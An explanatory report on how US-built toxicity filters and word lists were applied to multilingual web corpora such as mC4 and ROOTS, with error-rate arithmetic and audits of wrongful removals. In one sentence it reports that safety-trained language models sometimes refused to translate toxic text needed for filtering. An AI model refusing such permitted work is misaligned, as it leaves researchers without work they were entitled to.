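# Applying US-built toxicity filters to multilingual and non-Western web corpora

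## How web text is filtered for toxicity, and how errors differ by language

Toxicity filters remove offensive or harmful pages from web text used to train language models. Many of their word lists and classifiers were made in the United States or rely on Americans' judgments of English text. Developers have extended them to well over a hundred languages through translation or cross-lingual transfer.

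A language model first learns from a large body of text, called a pretraining corpus, before its builders train it to behave as an assistant. Most open corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) puts the archive at around 250 billion pages in late 2023, with 3 to 5 billion more added every month. That is too much for people to read, so builders use a series of automatic filters. Some remove duplicates or pages in the wrong language. Others remove toxic pages, where "toxic" covers a mixture of rude, hateful, threatening, obscene or sexual text that varies by tool.

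Developers filter web text for toxicity mainly because models reproduce the kind of text they are trained on. *FinGPT* (2023), a project that built language models for Finnish, reported that its models, trained on text that had passed a toxicity filter, produced toxic output less than half as often as earlier Finnish models trained without such a filter. The two sets of models differed in other ways too, so the filter may not explain the whole reduction. Albalak and colleagues, however, cite an experiment in which models trained on filtered text wrote fewer toxic passages but became worse at recognising toxicity, which matters if the model will later be used for moderation.

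### Four kinds of filter

The simplest tool is the banned-word list. A program compares every word on a page with the list and removes the whole page if any word matches, regardless of the page's length or how the word is used. It can therefore remove medical advice that names a body part as well as pornography. Google used lists of this kind to filter mC4, its multilingual corpus.

A flagged-word ratio allows more listed words on long pages than on short ones. The filter divides the number of listed words by the total number of words on the page, and removes the page if the result exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 1%, a 2,000-word article with nineteen listed words is kept, while a 20-word comment with one is removed. There is no agreed threshold. Albalak and colleagues say it is often unclear whether one match or several should justify dropping an entire document.

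Website blocklists filter pages by address and ignore their text, so they cannot misread a sentence. RefinedWeb, the corpus behind the Falcon models from Abu Dhabi, excludes pages from blocked domains and pages whose addresses match words on a curated list. These filters catch only what their lists cover, and people who browse mainly in English are unlikely to know many Thai or Amharic sites worth blocking.

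The fourth kind, the toxicity classifier, is a model trained on thousands of comments that people have labeled as toxic or not. It learns which features go with the label and then scores new text. The builder again picks a threshold and removes everything above it. Scoring billions of pages is expensive, so many builders use very light classifiers that rely on little more than which words occur. Others send text to an outside service whose workings they cannot inspect, such as Perspective API, Google's comment classifier.

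The choice of filter makes a large difference even within English. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, ran seven filters over samples of English pages from Common Crawl and counted how many sentences naming real people each one removed. A word list from the image company Shutterstock removed 2.3% of the sentences that named Western men and 4.2% of those that named Western women. Perspective API, at the setting they used, removed between 0.11% and 0.13%. They also read 55 technical reports on English-language models and found that descriptions of filtering had become less detailed over time. They found no mention of a filtering strategy for ten models, including Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2, so it is unclear whether those models had one.

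### Three routes into a new language

English has the most labelled examples, while someone building a filter for Ukrainian or Telugu often has none. One workaround is to translate the material used to build an English filter. For a word list, each entry is replaced with an equivalent, but the equivalent may also have an innocent meaning, and in a language with many word endings it matches only one form of the word. For a classifier, the labelled English comments are machine-translated and used to train a new model. Each translated comment keeps its original label, even if the translation has lost the insult. Because of this risk, Dementieva, Khylenko and Groh (2024), in *Cross-lingual Text Classification Transfer*, had three native speakers of Ukrainian compare samples from two translation systems. They chose the system that kept more of the toxic vocabulary.

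Another way is to translate each page into English and score it with the unmodified English filter. This needs no training, but the translator has to run on every page in the corpus. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026) warns that translation errors directly affect the score, especially with dialect, mixed-language text and complex word forms. Translation can also soften an insult or add one.

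The remaining option is to use a multilingual model. XLM-RoBERTa, a widely used model from Meta, was trained on raw text in about a hundred languages and represents similar sentences in different languages in similar ways. A builder can train it further on English toxic comments and then apply it to Turkish or Thai, hoping it will detect toxicity there too. Dan and colleagues find that this works unevenly, with weaker results for dialects, languages with little text online and some scripts.

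### Translating first against classifying directly

*Translate, then Detect* (Bell, Sánchez and colleagues, 2025) compared translating text into English before classifying it with classifying the original text directly, in 17 languages. They used ten human-labelled collections, ranging from 500 samples in Hebrew to 21,000 in Brazilian Portuguese. For each language, they compared the best combination they could find of a translation system and an English-capable classifier with the best available classifier for the original text. They treated off-the-shelf classifiers trained on other kinds of data separately from classifiers trained on data from the same collection as the test.

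Their measure was the AUC (area under the curve), which summarizes a filter's performance across all possible thresholds. It equals the chance that the filter scores a randomly chosen toxic text higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect filter has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

| Language | Translated, then classified | Off-the-shelf classifier on the original | Classifier trained on matching data |
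|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 0.99 | – | 0.88 |
| Arabic (Levantine) | 0.89 | 0.92 | – |
| French | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| German | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Hebrew | 0.44 | 0.44 | – |
| Hindi | 0.44 | 0.46 | – |
| Italian | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Kannada | 0.45 | 0.42 | – |
| Malayalam | 0.45 | 0.38 | – |
| Portuguese | 0.79 | 0.69 | – |
| Russian | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| Spanish | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
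| Tamil | 0.44 | 0.42 | – |
| Telugu | 0.49 | 0.43 | – |
| Thai | 0.67 | 0.57 | – |
| Turkish | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Ukrainian | 0.85 | 0.64 | – |

Translation outperformed the off-the-shelf classifier in 13 of 16 languages. Part of that advantage could come from having more combinations to choose from, but translation still did better in 12 of 16 when Bell and colleagues held the classifier fixed. It outperformed classifiers trained on matching data in only three of seven languages (Amharic, German and Turkish).

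The count of wins doesn't show that both approaches scored below 0.5, worse than chance, in Hebrew, Hindi, Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu. Even the approach that won in Telugu did worse than random guessing. The data for the five Indian languages come from a single collection of abusive comments. The low scores may therefore be partly due to a mismatch between that collection's labels and what the classifiers were trained to label as toxic, and the experiment cannot separate this from poor language coverage. The Amharic score of 0.99 is also odd, since Amharic had the least web text of all 17 languages, and translation otherwise tended to help more when a language had more text and better translation quality. Bell and colleagues advise reading their results as general trends because the collections differ in source and labelling scheme.

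General-purpose language models with safety training sometimes refused to translate toxic text, which is the text the filter needs to detect. Extra training on translation examples lowered the refusal rate in every language.

None of the classifiers in this comparison was trained on translated examples. Dementieva and colleagues tested that option in Ukrainian, using the F1 score, which accounts for both false alarms and misses and equals 1 for a perfect filter. Translating the input into English scored 0.58, prompting a mostly English language model scored 0.75, and training XLM-RoBERTa on translated comments scored 0.77. The toxic half of their test came from tweets selected by toxic keywords, and some of the harmless half came from news and fiction, so a filter could score well by detecting swear words or differences in genre. *Toxicity Detection in Finnish Using Machine Translation* (Eskelinen,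 Silvala and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar ordering on comments from a Finnish forum, where training on translated data beat direct transfer from English. For builders with the resources to train a classifier for each language, translating the training data looks like a better use of machine translation than translating the input, though results from two languages are weak evidence for a general rule.

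### Error rates, and why removal rates mislead

AUC averages performance across thresholds, but a working filter uses only one. At that threshold, a false positive is an acceptable page that the filter marks as toxic, and a false negative is a toxic page that it misses.

False-positive rate = acceptable pages removed ÷ all acceptable pages

False-negative rate = toxic pages kept ÷ all toxic pages

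Removal rate = all pages removed ÷ all pages

The removal rate is the figure that builders can compute without anyone reading a page. It is not an error rate, since it mixes correct and mistaken removals. If *p* is the share of pages that are toxic, then:

Removal rate = *p* × (1 − false-negative rate) + (1 − *p*) × false-positive rate

On the web, *p* is usually small, so the second term can easily outweigh the first. Suppose two languages each have 1,000,000 pages, 2% of them toxic. In language A, the filter catches 80% of toxic pages and has a false-positive rate of 1%. In language B, it catches 50% and has a false-positive rate of 8%.

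| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic pages | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Toxic pages removed | 16,000 | 10,000 |
| Toxic pages missed | 4,000 | 10,000 |
| Acceptable pages | 980,000 | 980,000 |
| Acceptable pages removed | 9,800 | 78,400 |
| Removal rate | 2.6% | 8.8% |
| Share of removals that are correct | 62% | 11% |

The web is equally toxic in both languages, but the filter removes eight times as many acceptable pages in language B and misses more toxic ones. Someone who saw only the removal rates might conclude that the web in language B is more than three times as toxic.

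Similar arithmetic applies to commercial products. *SITO* (2026), an audit of a text-safety service in English, Ukrainian and Surzhyk (a mixture of Ukrainian and Russian), found that the service flagged only 1.3% of harmless English test cases. But if 1% of real traffic were harmful, only 18% to 36% of its flags would be correct in three categories, including bullying. The false-positive rate on original Ukrainian text was higher, at 4.3%, though the margins of error overlap. All the Ukrainian false positives were harmless text deliberately written to closely resemble harmful text, and the rate on Ukrainian translations of the English cases was 0.8%. A gap between two languages may therefore come largely from the test sentences rather than the languages.

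Changing a model's set-up, like moving its threshold, trades one kind of error for the other. In *Large Language Models for Toxic Language Detection in Low-Resource Balkan Languages* (2025), GPT-4.1 wrongly flagged 86 harmless comments but missed 962 toxic ones. Giving an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, context with each comment reduced its misses from 811 to 480 but raised its false positives from 332 to 467. About half the comments in that test were toxic. On a web corpus, where harmless pages far outnumber toxic ones, the same rise in the false positive rate would flag many more harmless pages for each extra toxic page caught.

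A single threshold can also produce different error rates for different groups of speakers. *How AI Fails* (2025) found that one toxicity model had a higher false-positive rate for posts in African American English than for posts in standard American English at every threshold. One remedy is to calibrate each language separately. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), a translation project covering 1,600 languages, used a toxicity classifier to check whether translations had added insults. It ran the classifier on professionally written harmless sentences, subtracted each language's average score, and set thresholds to give roughly 5% false positives. The method is attractive for small languages because it needs no toxic examples, but without them it can't estimate how much toxic text gets through. A 5% false-positive rate is also high at web scale, and in the invented example it would remove 49,000 acceptable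 pages from each language.

### Linguistic error and normative disagreement

To compute a false-positive rate, someone has to decide which pages are acceptable. A complaint that a filter removed an acceptable page can mean two things.

When a filter flags text that speakers of the language do not find offensive, the cause may be linguistic error, meaning that the filter got the language wrong. A listed obscenity may have the same spelling as an ordinary word in another language, or a classifier may score a neutral sentence as toxic because it names an ethnic group. The cause can also be normative disagreement, in which the filter interprets the language correctly but applies a different standard of offensiveness. For example, a classifier may correctly score a coarse oath as profanity in a country where readers regard such oaths as everyday speech. Better translation or vocabulary will not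 remove this kind of disagreement.

*Multilingual HateCheck* (Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues, 2022) measures linguistic error fairly cleanly. Native-speaking experts wrote short test sentences in ten languages, mostly from templates, and made each one plainly hateful or plainly not. The team then tested a multilingual model trained on Spanish, Italian and Portuguese hate-speech data. On neutral sentences that merely mention a protected group, such as a religion or nationality, the model was right 88.6% of the time in Polish and 44.3% in Arabic. On sentences that negate a hateful statement, its accuracy was low in every language, ranging from 43.6% in Mandarin to 10.0% in Hindi. These negation failures are linguistic errors rather than cultural disagreements, because Hindi speakers with opposite views about manners would still agree that a sentence contains a "not". The sentences were hard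 by design, so the figures do not predict error rates on ordinary web pages.

That agreement makes linguistic error measurable without choosing whose sense of offence counts, but it holds only as long as the test is limited to clear cases. Röttger and colleagues told their annotators to set aside their personal views and apply a written definition of hate speech, whose list of protected groups follows "Western legal consensus". A different list would change some of the labels, but not whether the model had detected the negation.

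When readers disagree about norms, there is no fixed standard for counting a filter's mistakes. Suppose a filter removes 1,000 pages because of one mild oath. If a panel of readers in one country finds 900 of those pages acceptable and a panel in another finds 200 acceptable, the filter has made 900 mistakes by the first panel's standard and 200 by the second's. Hiring more readers would make each figure more precise but would not help anyone choose between them. Many published datasets contain such a choice without stating it, because they collapse the disagreement among annotators into a single label, as Dan and colleagues point out. A false-positive rate computed from such labels counts misread sentences and differences in norms together, and the two can't be separated using the rate alone.

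## mC4: one set of banned-word lists applied across 101 languages

mC4 is a pretraining corpus in 101 languages, which researchers at Google built from Common Crawl in 2020 to train a multilingual model called mT5. Other builders have reused it, including those behind CulturaX, so a page that its filter removed may be missing from later corpora too. An American stock-image company compiled the filter's banned-word lists for its search box, and Google had already used the English one on an English-only corpus, C4.

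### From search suggestions to training data

Shutterstock's engineers made a list of words to keep obscenities out of the suggestions that appear as someone types in the site's search box. They published it as Shutterstock's *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words*. In the accompanying notes, Shutterstock concedes that the choice of words is subjective. Its test was "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?", and it adds that the answer varies with culture and language.

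If a harmless word is on the list, a search box won't suggest it, which is a minor problem because the user can still type it in full. A corpus filter that uses the list deletes the whole of any page containing the word.

Google engineers built C4 (Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus) from a single Common Crawl snapshot of April 2019 to train an English model called T5. In *9 Ways To See A Dataset* (2023), Orr interviewed one of C4's creators about why the team used a ready-made list of banned words. The team had nine engineers, none of whom was responsible for the dataset. They were reluctant to impose their own beliefs about good web content and had no time to curate pages by hand. Google also would not have let them publish their own exclusion list. The creator called the public list "the best bad option". Using it spared the team from choosing the words, but it meant that Shutterstock's choices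 determined what text a language model was trained on.

The English list has over 400 entries, ranging from slurs to ordinary words such as "sex". According to code distributed with Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for C4*, the filter first discards lines that have fewer than three words or do not end in a full stop, question mark, exclamation mark or quotation mark. It then searches the remaining lines and drops the whole page if it finds a listed word with a character other than the letters a to z on either side.

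These details affect which pages are kept. A listed word in a menu or an unpunctuated headline doesn't get the page removed, because the program has already deleted that line. The filter also misses a listed word at the start of a line, since the search pattern requires a character before it, and misses a plural if the list has only the singular. Gaps like these may partly explain why C4 contained the word "swastika" more than 72,000 times although it was on the list, a Washington Post finding that Orr recounts.

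### The audit of English C4

Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, compared C4 with a version that went through every filter except the word list. The corpus had 395 million pages and 198 billion tokens (words and punctuation marks) without the list, and 365 million pages and 156 billion tokens with it. The list removed about 8% of the pages but 21% of the text, so the average removed page was more than three times as long as the average surviving one. Removing a page for a single match tends to have this effect, because a long page, such as a court judgment, has more chances to contain a listed word than a short one, such as an advertisement.

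To find out what the removed pages were about, the auditors used a program to sort a random sample of 100,000 into 50 groups by vocabulary. Sixteen groups, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others centred on science, medicine and health, or on law and politics. The list therefore removed much more than pornography. The groups do not show how many removals were wrong, because a group about politics can include hateful pages and a largely sexual group can include sex education.

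Of 22 search patterns for gender, sexual orientation, race and religion, Dodge and colleagues found that those for sexual orientation were most strongly associated with removal. They read a random sample of 50 removed pages mentioning "lesbian" and "gay", and judged 22% and 36% of them, respectively, to be non-offensive or non-sexual. Several were about same-sex marriage or dating. With so few pages, these percentages are only rough estimates of the filter's error rate for these words.

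The audit also compared varieties of English, using a model that other researchers had trained on 60 million tweets with known locations, combined with US census data on race and ethnicity. For each page, the model gave probabilities for four varieties, and the auditors assigned the page to the most likely one.

| Variety assigned to the page | Removed by the word list | Share of final C4 |
|---|---|---|
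| African American English | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% | 0.09% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% | 97.8% |
| Other | 7.2% | about 2% |

These are removal rates, so they don't show how many acceptable pages the list removed from each group. The labels are also uncertain, since a model trained on tweets may work poorly on long web pages, and it may classify a page as African American English partly because of words on the list. Some of the gap probably reflects a disagreement about norms rather than a failure to understand English. One listed word is a slur that Black Americans have reclaimed, and Dodge and colleagues cite research showing that it is less offensive when a Black speaker uses it. The list doesn't account for who is speaking, so even within the United States it reflects only one view of what is offensive.

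Based on the removal rates, pages classed as African American English made up only about 0.11% of the corpus before the list was applied. The list reduced that share further, but most of the scarcity in the last column comes from something earlier, whether the makeup of the web, the other filters or the tweet-trained model.

All the named varieties in the table are American. The audit did not measure how the list treated Indian or Nigerian English, and C4 had little of either. In a sample of 175,000 addresses, India hosted 3.4% as many pages as the United States, and Nigeria hosted 0.03% as many. Hosting is only a rough guide to where an author lives, since many sites use foreign servers.

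### How Google built mC4

In *mT5* (2020), Xue, Constant and colleagues wanted to change the English recipe as little as possible. One monthly crawl had been enough for English, but some languages are scarce online, so they used all 71 that Common Crawl had released by then.

The mC4 team could not keep the rule about punctuation at the end of a line, because many languages don't use English punctuation marks. Instead they required each page to have at least three lines of 200 or more characters. This requirement is uneven across languages, since 200 characters is two or three sentences of English but a substantial paragraph of Chinese, which conveys more meaning per character. Dropping the punctuation rule may also have exposed more of each page to the word lists, because the program no longer removed menus and headlines for lacking a full stop.

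The team then removed lines that also appeared on other pages, followed by pages containing listed words. Finally, they used a language detector called cld3 to assign each page a main language and discarded pages where its confidence was below 70%. The English corpus had used a different detector and a 99% threshold. Every language with at least 10,000 remaining pages went into the corpus. The detector's labels covered 107 languages, but six were alternative spellings, such as Russian in the Latin alphabet.

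By Orr's count, the word lists covered 28 languages in 2023, including Esperanto and Klingon. Klingon, a language from *Star Trek*, is not in mC4, so at most 27 of the corpus's 101 languages could have had a list, and at least 74 had none. Shutterstock had invited anyone to add words as they saw fit, particularly in languages other than English, so coverage depended partly on who volunteered.

Xue and colleagues do not explain which list they applied to which page, or what they did with pages in languages that had no list. They describe the word filter as running before language detection, but a program cannot choose the Japanese list before identifying a page as Japanese. *UNIMAX* (Chung, Constant and colleagues, 2023), a later Google paper that revised mC4, refers to terms that remove pages from "the language in question", which suggests a separate list for each language and some form of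 language detection before filtering. If so, pages in at least 74 languages probably went through without any word check, so the lists removed neither harmless nor toxic pages in those languages.

### Listed strings inside harmless words

In English, spaces and punctuation show where a word begins and ends. A program that ignores them flags harmless words that contain banned ones. Programmers call this the Scunthorpe problem, after an English town whose name contains an obscenity. C4's program avoided it by requiring a character other than a to z on both sides of a match, so it didn't match the obscenity inside "Scunthorpe".

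The same rule fails in Chinese and Japanese, which don't normally put spaces between words. Because their characters are not letters from a to z, the rule counts every neighbouring character as the edge of a word, so the program finds a listed string wherever it occurs.

Japanese words, like the place name Scunthorpe, can contain a vulgar word by accident. The gambling game pachinko is written パチンコ, and its last three characters, チンコ (*chinko*), are a vulgar word for penis. If a list contained チンコ, a program using C4's rule would delete pages giving the opening hours of pachinko parlours, reports on the gambling industry and advice on treating addiction, even though a Japanese reader would not see the vulgar word in any of them.

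Single-character entries can wrongly remove even more pages. The Chinese character 性 (*xìng*) can mean "sex", but it also forms abstract nouns, like "-ity" in English. It appears in 可能性 ("possibility") and 安全性 ("safety"), and at the start of 性能 ("performance", as of an engine). A list containing 性 would remove safety manuals and car reviews. These examples illustrate the problem but are not confirmed entries, because Chung and colleagues do not name the terms that caused problems in mC4.

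A listed string can even span two words. The phrase 研究生命 ("to study life") combines 研究 ("to study") and 生命 ("life"), but its first three characters also spell 研究生 ("graduate student"). If "graduate student" were an insult on the list, the filter would remove biology pages containing this phrase. Splitting text into words before searching would prevent many of these matches, but it would introduce its own errors and take more computing time.

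Stricter word boundaries help in European languages but do not solve the problem in Chinese. A Dutch adaptation of the C4 code, hosted by Hugging Face, counts letters of any alphabet as parts of a word. Under the original rule, an English page quoting the Spanish word "sexólogo" ("sexologist") would match "sex", because ó is not between a and z. The Dutch version avoids this mistake. In Chinese, however, it would match a listed word only when punctuation, a space or the edge of the text stood on each side, so it would miss nearly every use within a sentence, whereas the original rule would match almost everywhere.

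### The 2023 revision

Chung and colleagues updated mC4 while studying how to balance languages in training. Their version, 3.1.0, added pages crawled up to August 2022 and changed how the filters worked.

| | C4 | mC4 | mC4, version 3.1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Languages | English | 101 | 101 |
| Monthly crawls | 1 | 71 | 86 |
| Language confidence required | 99% | 70% | 95% |
| Entries used from each list | All | All | All except those matching over 10% of a language's pages |
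| Pages with a listed word | Removed | Removed | Removed, except a random 0.1% |

All the terms that matched more than 10% of a language's pages were in Chinese or Japanese. They produced frequent false positives because they occurred inside common, inoffensive words. Dropping them more than doubled the size of the Chinese part of the corpus, which means that a few entries had been blocking over half of the Chinese text that passed every other filter. Most of the Chinese web is unlikely to be obscene, so the great majority of those removals were probably mistakes.

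The removal rates were too high to be plausible, which is strong evidence of linguistic error rather than normative disagreement.

Chinese was scarce in the earlier mC4 relative to its number of speakers, and the corpus had 70 times as much English text as Chinese. Chinese was also among the five most underrepresented languages in mT5's training compared with its share of the world's native speakers, along with Punjabi, Yoruba, Bengali and Hindi. In mC4 version 3.1.0, the ratio of English to Chinese is about 24 to 1, with 13.4 trillion characters of English and 556 billion of Chinese. Newer crawls and stricter language detection also affected these totals, so the word lists do not account for the whole change.

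It is harder to tell whether the missing pages made mT5 worse at Chinese. Chung and colleagues trained two models that differed only in which version of the corpus they used, and tested them on XNLI, which measures how well a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. Average accuracy across languages was 77.6% with the old corpus and 77.7% with the new, but that average could hide a change in Chinese. The training method also gave equal shares to all languages with plenty of text, so the recovered Chinese pages would have added variety more than volume. A test of sentence logic would reveal little about missing topics, such as medicine or gambling.

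The 10% cut-off catches only the entries that match most often. The dataset catalogue for TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software, lists 85.2 million Japanese pages in version 3.1.0. A term that matched 1% of Japanese pages would have removed roughly 860,000 of them and stayed on the list, even if every match was a false positive. Several terms below the cut-off could together remove far more than 10% of pages. A mild oath that many readers accept could also stay on the list, because the cut-off doesn't account for whether speakers find a term offensive.

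The cut-off also does not reveal toxic pages that the lists miss. This is probably a larger problem in languages where words change their endings. In Finnish, *talo* means "house", *talossa* "in the house" and *talosta* "out of the house". If a volunteer lists only the dictionary form of an insult, the filter misses most of its forms. The removal rate is then low, which could be mistaken for a sign that the pages are clean or the filter is precise. Chung and colleagues did not measure false negatives in any language, so it is unclear how much toxic text stayed in the Finnish or Turkish parts of mC4.

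The filter keeps a random 0.1% of matching pages because Chung and colleagues wanted models to have some exposure to every listed term, which they expected to help with toxicity detection. This readmits many pages in English, where the corpus has 3.9 billion, but very few in a small language. The Esperanto corpus has about 560,000 pages. If the Esperanto list matched 1% of the pages it checked, the rule would let through about six, far too few to show how speakers use each word. The exception also does almost nothing to reduce false positives, because the filter still removes 99.9% of wrongly matched pages.

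### Pages checked against the wrong list

Choosing a word list by language works only if the program identifies the language correctly. *Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues, 2022) audited five web-crawled corpora, including mC4, and found that language labels were often wrong. An early version of the audit drew on 51 volunteers who together spoke 70 languages. Citing that version, Chung and colleagues give Marathi, an Indian language, as a severe example. Only 40% of the pages labelled as Marathi in an earlier release of mC4 were well-formed Marathi, while 50% were in other languages and 10% were not language at all.

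If the language detector mislabels a page, the page may be checked against the wrong list or none at all. The Swedish word for "six" is "sex", which is on the English list, so a Swedish recipe calling for six eggs would match if the detector labelled it English. An obscene page can escape removal if the detector assigns it to a language without a list. These errors also distort removal rates, because the figures for "Marathi" then describe a mixture of languages. A native speaker who finds the Marathi list sound would still not know how well it works on the pages it is used to check.

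Chung and colleagues raised the required confidence from 70% to 95% on the existing corpus, inspected several hundred pages from a selection of languages, and saw a clear drop in mislabelled ones. The stricter threshold removed only 6.1% of pages overall, but 86% of Welsh, 85% of Sindhi and 84% of Luxembourgish. A small language can lose more text to a language filter than to any list of obscenities. Some of the discarded Welsh pages may have been real Welsh, since a low-confidence label can still be correct.

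The TensorFlow catalogue lists 3.65 billion pages of mC4 version 3.1.0 under undetermined languages, in addition to about 9 billion pages with a language label. Anyone who trains on the undetermined pages cannot assume that they were screened with a banned-word list in the right language.

### Whether to use the lists at all

Dodge and colleagues recommend against using blocklists to build corpora from the web. They measured uneven removals, and they argue that whether a word offends depends on who uses it and where, which a list cannot account for. They also point out that hateful text need not contain any listed word. Blocklists miss innuendo and condescension, so a corpus builder can delete a fifth of the text and still keep much of what the filter was supposed to remove.

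The first argument for word lists is that searching a page for a few hundred strings takes far less computing power than running a neural classifier. The blog post *Negative words can be harmful* calls word lists fundamentally problematic because toxicity depends on context, but acknowledges that they are easy to apply to very large corpora. It criticizes the Shutterstock list in particular as outdated and recommends replacing it with another list.

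Lists are also easy to inspect and repair. Dodge and colleagues could compare C4 with and without the list because the rule was public. Chung and colleagues could trace the lost Chinese pages to particular entries and delete only those. A classifier that gave the same pages high toxicity scores would be much harder to correct, because no single line in it causes the error.

For mC4, that advantage went largely unused until after mT5 had trained on the depleted text. The lists were public when Google built the corpus in 2020, and someone who read Chinese could have spotted a very common string in minutes, but the correction came only with the 2023 paper. Publishing a list also doesn't ensure that anyone maintains it. In July 2024, Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, recorded 100 open issues (problems or suggestions that nobody had closed) for Shutterstock's lists.

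The Chinese failure is therefore a stronger argument against applying lists without reading them than against using lists at all. mC4's builders would have caught it if they had run each list over a sample, counted the matches for every entry, and had a speaker of the language read some of the pages that the most frequent entries removed. This check would have saved more than half of the Chinese text, though it would not settle whether a mild swear word belongs on the list or find the insults that the list misses. The builders of ROOTS, a corpus released in 2022, went further and asked speakers to revise the lists.

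## ROOTS: word lists and thresholds chosen by speakers of each language

ROOTS is the 1.6-terabyte pretraining corpus behind BLOOM, an open-access multilingual language model from 2022. BigScience, a year-long research collaboration, asked native speakers to revise the word lists and set the thresholds for filtering crawled pages. It told them to limit the lists to pornographic vocabulary, so the ROOTS filter was meant to remove a narrower range of content than the mC4 filter.

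BigScience grew out of Hugging Face and French research groups in 2021 and trained BLOOM on a French public supercomputer. *BLOOM* (2022), the paper introducing the model, reports more than 1,200 registered participants from 38 countries, with the largest group from the United States.

### Chosen sources and crawled pages

The corpus covers 46 natural languages, counting simplified and traditional Chinese separately, and 13 programming languages. BigScience began with eight of the world's largest languages and later added more African and Indian ones. Any group of three or more fluent participants could add another language if they agreed to choose its sources and guide the processing.

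*The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues, 2023) divides the text into two parts. Participants picked the sources for one part, 62% of the text, including Wikipedia, film subtitles, parliamentary records and scientific papers. This part also includes web text. Participants proposed websites, whose pages the team retrieved from Common Crawl, and chose ready-made web collections such as WuDao, which supplied much of the Chinese text.

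The other 38% came from OSCAR, a multilingual collection of pages from the February 2021 Common Crawl snapshot. BigScience added it because the chosen sources supplied only about two-thirds of the text needed for its computing budget, and because it wanted BLOOM to be comparable with earlier models, which had relied heavily on web crawls.

ROOTS used the flagged-word filter on its OSCAR portion. According to *BLOOM*, the people who chose the sources should judge content, because they were more accountable than a program. The automatic filters were meant only to select text "written by humans for humans". But nobody had chosen the websites in OSCAR, so a fluent, hateful page could enter ROOTS without anyone judging its source and without passing through a filter designed to catch it.

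ROOTS included OSCAR text in only 13 languages, those for which native speakers had supplied thresholds. mC4, by contrast, had kept pages in at least 74 languages that had no word list.

The stricter rule kept out unchecked pages but may have reduced the amount of text. ROOTS has 485 gigabytes of English, 0.09 of Yoruba and 0.014 of Igbo. Missing OSCAR pages explain only part of this gap, because Yoruba and Igbo have little text online. Tamil has 8 gigabytes without OSCAR, nearly three times as much as Urdu has with it. The rule didn't cover other crawled collections, so Nepali pages from a different Common Crawl corpus came in among the chosen sources.

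### What speakers put on the lists

For each language, speakers started from existing lists and deleted entries. Laurençon and colleagues do not name those lists, so some of the surviving words may still have been an American compiler's choice. The instructions were:

- Keep only words that people associate with pornography and always use in a sexual context.
- Remove words with medical, scientific or everyday uses, and colloquial words that do not always refer to pornography.
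- Remove all insults.
- Remove all words referring to race or sexual orientation.

Laurençon and colleagues also asked contributors to "err on the side of high precision", which meant leaving doubtful words off the lists even if some pornography got through. These rules would remove "sex" from the English list, because it appears in biology textbooks, as well as "gay" and "lesbian". *BLOOM* cites Dodge and colleagues' audit of C4 as an example of the damage that word lists can do to text by and about minorities.

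Hugging Face's record of changes to the filtering tool gives a rough idea of how short the lists became. In January 2022 a developer renamed "badwords" to "flagged words" and added a new list of 68 words. The list was probably for English, since users couldn't choose a language in the tool until three days later. If so, it was about a sixth as long as Shutterstock's English list, though BigScience may have changed it again before filtering.

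Toxicity in ROOTS therefore means pornography, mainly spam pages stuffed with keywords to attract search engines. BigScience also considered pornographic pages more likely to be shocking or sexist, so it was judging content as well as quality. The filter did not target racist abuse or threats in any language.

This narrow definition avoids much of the disagreement about values that other filters provoke, because people who disagree about mild swear words can still agree that a page of pornographic keywords is spam. But the speakers had no say in the definition. An Indonesian contributor who considered blasphemy more harmful than pornography could not add blasphemous words. BigScience's decision to leave insults in the corpus applied to every language, regardless of what its speakers thought.

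### How the ratio works

The speakers used a program published by Hugging Face that converts a page to lower case, splits it into words and strips punctuation and other symbols from the ends of each word. It keeps the page if the share of words on the list is at or below the threshold. With a threshold of zero, it works like a banned-word list and removes any page that contains a listed word.

The table applies both rules to five invented pages. The 1% threshold is also invented, for illustration.

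| Page | Words | Listed words | Ratio | One match removes the page | 1% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical article on sexual health | 3,000 | 9 | 0.3% | Removed | Kept |
| News report on a trial of a pornographer | 1,200 | 6 | 0.5% | Removed | Kept |
| Pornographic spam | 80 | 16 | 20% | Removed | Removed |
| Parent asking how to block a pornographic site | 40 | 1 | 2.5% | Removed | Removed |
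| Pornographic story | 4,000 | 32 | 0.8% | Removed | Kept |

Filtering by ratio keeps the medical article and the news report but misclassifies two other pages. The parent's question is a false positive because, at this threshold, a single listed word is enough to remove a page of fewer than 100 words. The story is a false negative because its ordinary narrative dilutes the listed words. ROOTS had a separate filter for pages with very few words, which would have removed some short pages anyway.

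A little probability shows why the single-match rule is so hard on long pages. Suppose that one word in every 2,000 is a listed word that appears by chance. The probability that a page of *n* words contains at least one is:

1 − (1 − 1/2,000)ⁿ

If each word on a page has a 0.05% chance of being on the list, the chance that the page contains at least one listed word is about 10% for a 200-word page and 92% for a 5,000-word page. The expected ratio of listed words is 0.05% for both, so a ratio filter treats them much more alike. These estimates are approximate because they assume listed words occur independently, while real ones cluster by topic. They still fit the finding that the pages C4's list removed were more than three times as long as those it kept.

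### Finding the words in each language

For Chinese, which has no spaces between words, BigScience used a program to divide the text into likely words before the filter searched for matches. This should prevent many of the accidental matches that probably affected mC4, if the program finds the right word boundaries.

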